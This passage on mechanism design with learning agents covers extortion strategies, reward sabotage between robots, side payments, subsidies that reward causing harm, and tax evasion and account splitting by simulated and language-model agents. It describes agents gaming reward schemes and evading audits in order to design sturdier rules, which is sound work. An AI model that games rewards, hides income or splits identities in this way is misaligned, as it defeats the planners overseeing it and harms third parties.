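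For example, suppose two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The extorting agent cooperates with probability 0.6 if its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and defects if its opponent defected. An opponent that always cooperates averages 1.8 per round, compared with 1 if it always defects, so an ordinary learner has reason to cooperate. The extorting agent then averages 3.4. Its gain over mutual defection is 2.4, three times its opponent's gain of 0.8.

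This works only against opponents that adapt without anticipating the other side. In the same study, learning-aware agents trained against each other learned to cooperate fully. An agent can therefore protect itself by also modeling how others learn, but this requires more computation and more information about them.

*PIMbot* (2023) describes two simpler ways to sabotage a reward scheme between robots. In one, an agent ignores the rewards it receives and pursues only its original goal. In the other, it sends a constant reward so large that it outweighs everything else the recipient earns. The constant reward favors no action, but its size makes the differences between actions hard to detect. In a game that ends when the agents succeed, it also gives the recipient a reason to delay success. Capping rewards would limit the damage, and so would having the learner compare each reward with its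 recent average.

Payments between agents can benefit both at a third party's expense. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10 and 9. Normally the first wins, pays 9 and gains 1. If it instead pays its rival 2 to bid nothing, it gets the item for free and gains 8 after the payment, the rival gains 2, and the seller loses 9. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies owners who decide in advance what their agents will pay each other, and notes that side payments in auctions and voting are mainly a legal matter.

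Paying agents to repair harm could give them a reason to cause it. If a planner pays 3 for each unit of pollution removed, and removing a unit costs the agent 1, the agent gains 2 by adding a unit and then removing it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a learning agent discovers this. The problem cannot arise in Cleanup, because agents cannot add waste to the river.

The closest test is probably a simulation by Helou, in which an agent can reach its goal by a fast, polluting route or take a detour that reduces accumulated pollution. A subsidy for the detour lowered pollution. Helou set the subsidy to offset the cost of the detour, so the agent had little to gain from creating more pollution to clean up. The subsidy also didn't depend on the amount of pollution, so a larger one might have led the agent to take pointless detours. A planner can remove the incentive to pollute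 by charging as much for each unit of pollution added as it pays for each unit removed, but it has to know who caused the pollution. In the example, the agent would then lose 1 each time it polluted and cleaned up.

### Responses the simulation leaves out

A simulated agent can exploit only the actions its designers give it. Mi and colleagues report "tax evasion behavior" among households in TaxAI, but these households choose only how long to work and how much to save, so they cannot hide income. Households trained with a method called MADDPG worked less, consumed less and paid less tax than households in the same simulated economy that acted at random or followed a policy from a genetic algorithm. They also had much higher utility.

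Working less because of a tax is an ordinary response that the Saez formula already includes. The comparison also doesn't show that taxes caused these households to work less, since they might have done so without taxes.

TaxAI shows how a tax on income alone can collect little from the rich. In a test where the government aimed to maximize output, the richest tenth of households supplied about a third as much labor as the next 40% and paid a third as much income tax. They still paid more tax overall because TaxAI also taxes wealth.

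None of these tax simulations let an agent split its identity into several accounts. Under the US rates, an agent with 80 coins pays 13.46, but two accounts with 40 coins each would pay 9.31 between them. Rates that rise with income therefore discourage shifting income between years but reward splitting it between accounts. On AITRAP, the public platform where language-model agents earn credits, one agent with 600 credits in a day would pay 300 in tax, while three agents with 200 each would pay 150 in total. A flat rate removes both incentives. But if every account receives an equal share of the revenue, an agent still gains by opening more accounts, so the planner also has to verify who owns each one.

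Hiding income is a much larger problem in practice. The US tax authority estimates that individuals underreported their income taxes by an average of $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7% of what they owed (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025, *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*).

The usual defense is to audit people and fine those who cheat. Suppose an agent that is caught must pay the evaded tax plus a fine of f times that tax, and the chance of being caught is p. If the agent cares only about its average income, it gains nothing by evading when

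> p × (1 + f) ≥ 1.

If the fine equals the evaded tax, audits have to catch half of all evasion to make it unprofitable. If they catch only 1%, the fine has to be 99 times the evaded tax. Rare, large fines are also hard for a reinforcement learner to learn from. If an agent that evades has a 1% chance of being caught each year, about 90% of its ten-year episodes contain no fine, and evasion looks profitable in all of them.

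Several simulations include evasion. *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms* (2018) trains a firm that faces random audits, penalties and occasional amnesties. *Income Tax Evasion Dynamics* (2011) uses a model from physics in which people influence their neighbors' honesty. It finds a threshold for efficient audits, and suggests that real audit rates may be too low to curb evasion and that social influence can partly replace fines. Most such studies assume that some people evade. *Investigating Tax Evasion Emergence* (Lazebnik and Shami, 2025) instead combines a language model with deep reinforcement learning to study how evasion arises.

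Real audits have effects that the formula leaves out. Beer and colleagues found that face-to-face audits generally make people report more income afterward, while cheaper audits by mail sometimes make them report less. In a simulation where an audit is only a probability and a fine, the two kinds of audit would be identical.

Audits also cost money, but many bring in more than they cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an additional dollar spent auditing US taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for those with below-median incomes. Better targeting can raise the return further. Using Italian data on sole proprietors, Miller, Patacchini and coauthors found that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion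 by up to 39%. Like other planners that learn from the people they govern, the algorithm could be gamed by taxpayers who worked out how it selects returns and changed theirs to avoid an audit.

Legal avoidance is harder to simulate because it depends on the details of tax law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme test whether language models can check, complete and invent strategies for minimizing US taxes. They hope that progress on these tasks will reduce the revenue lost to wealthy, well-advised taxpayers. The same ability would let taxpayers' agents search for loopholes, including ones missing from a planner's simulation.

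### Fixed rules and adversarial training

A planner can remove the reason for holding back by committing to a rule that does not depend on what agents reveal. If the levy in the earlier example were fixed at 5, the agent would produce 10 in both years and keep 15 in total. The planner would collect 5 instead of the 2 it gets when the agent holds back. But an agent that could produce only 5 a year would lose its entire second-year output, because the planner no longer adjusts the levy to what each agent can produce.

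The commitment also has to be believable. Once the agent has shown that it can produce 10, the planner could collect more by raising the levy, and a planner that keeps learning will discover this. The planner therefore has to stop learning at some point or limit how much new information can change the rule. It seems to lose little by doing so in Gather-Trade-Build, where Gasztowtt and colleagues found a fixed schedule sufficient. It could lose more in a changing economy, since the AI Economist learned very different rates when agents started in different places.

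Adversarial training exposes the planner to manipulation before anyone uses its rules. Designers could let simulated agents hide income, open extra accounts or plan across several of the planner's updates, and reward them for whatever they gain. The planner would then learn rules that withstand these tactics, much as the AI Economist learned its rates alongside agents that shifted income. However, the agents can use only actions that the designers have thought of or found with a tool such as a language model.

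Training of this kind may never settle. If the planner audits mostly builders, evasion becomes more profitable for traders, and when the planner switches to traders, builders start evading again. The planner does better by choosing at random whom to audit, with probabilities that leave neither group an easy opportunity to evade. It then has to audit some agents that are probably honest.
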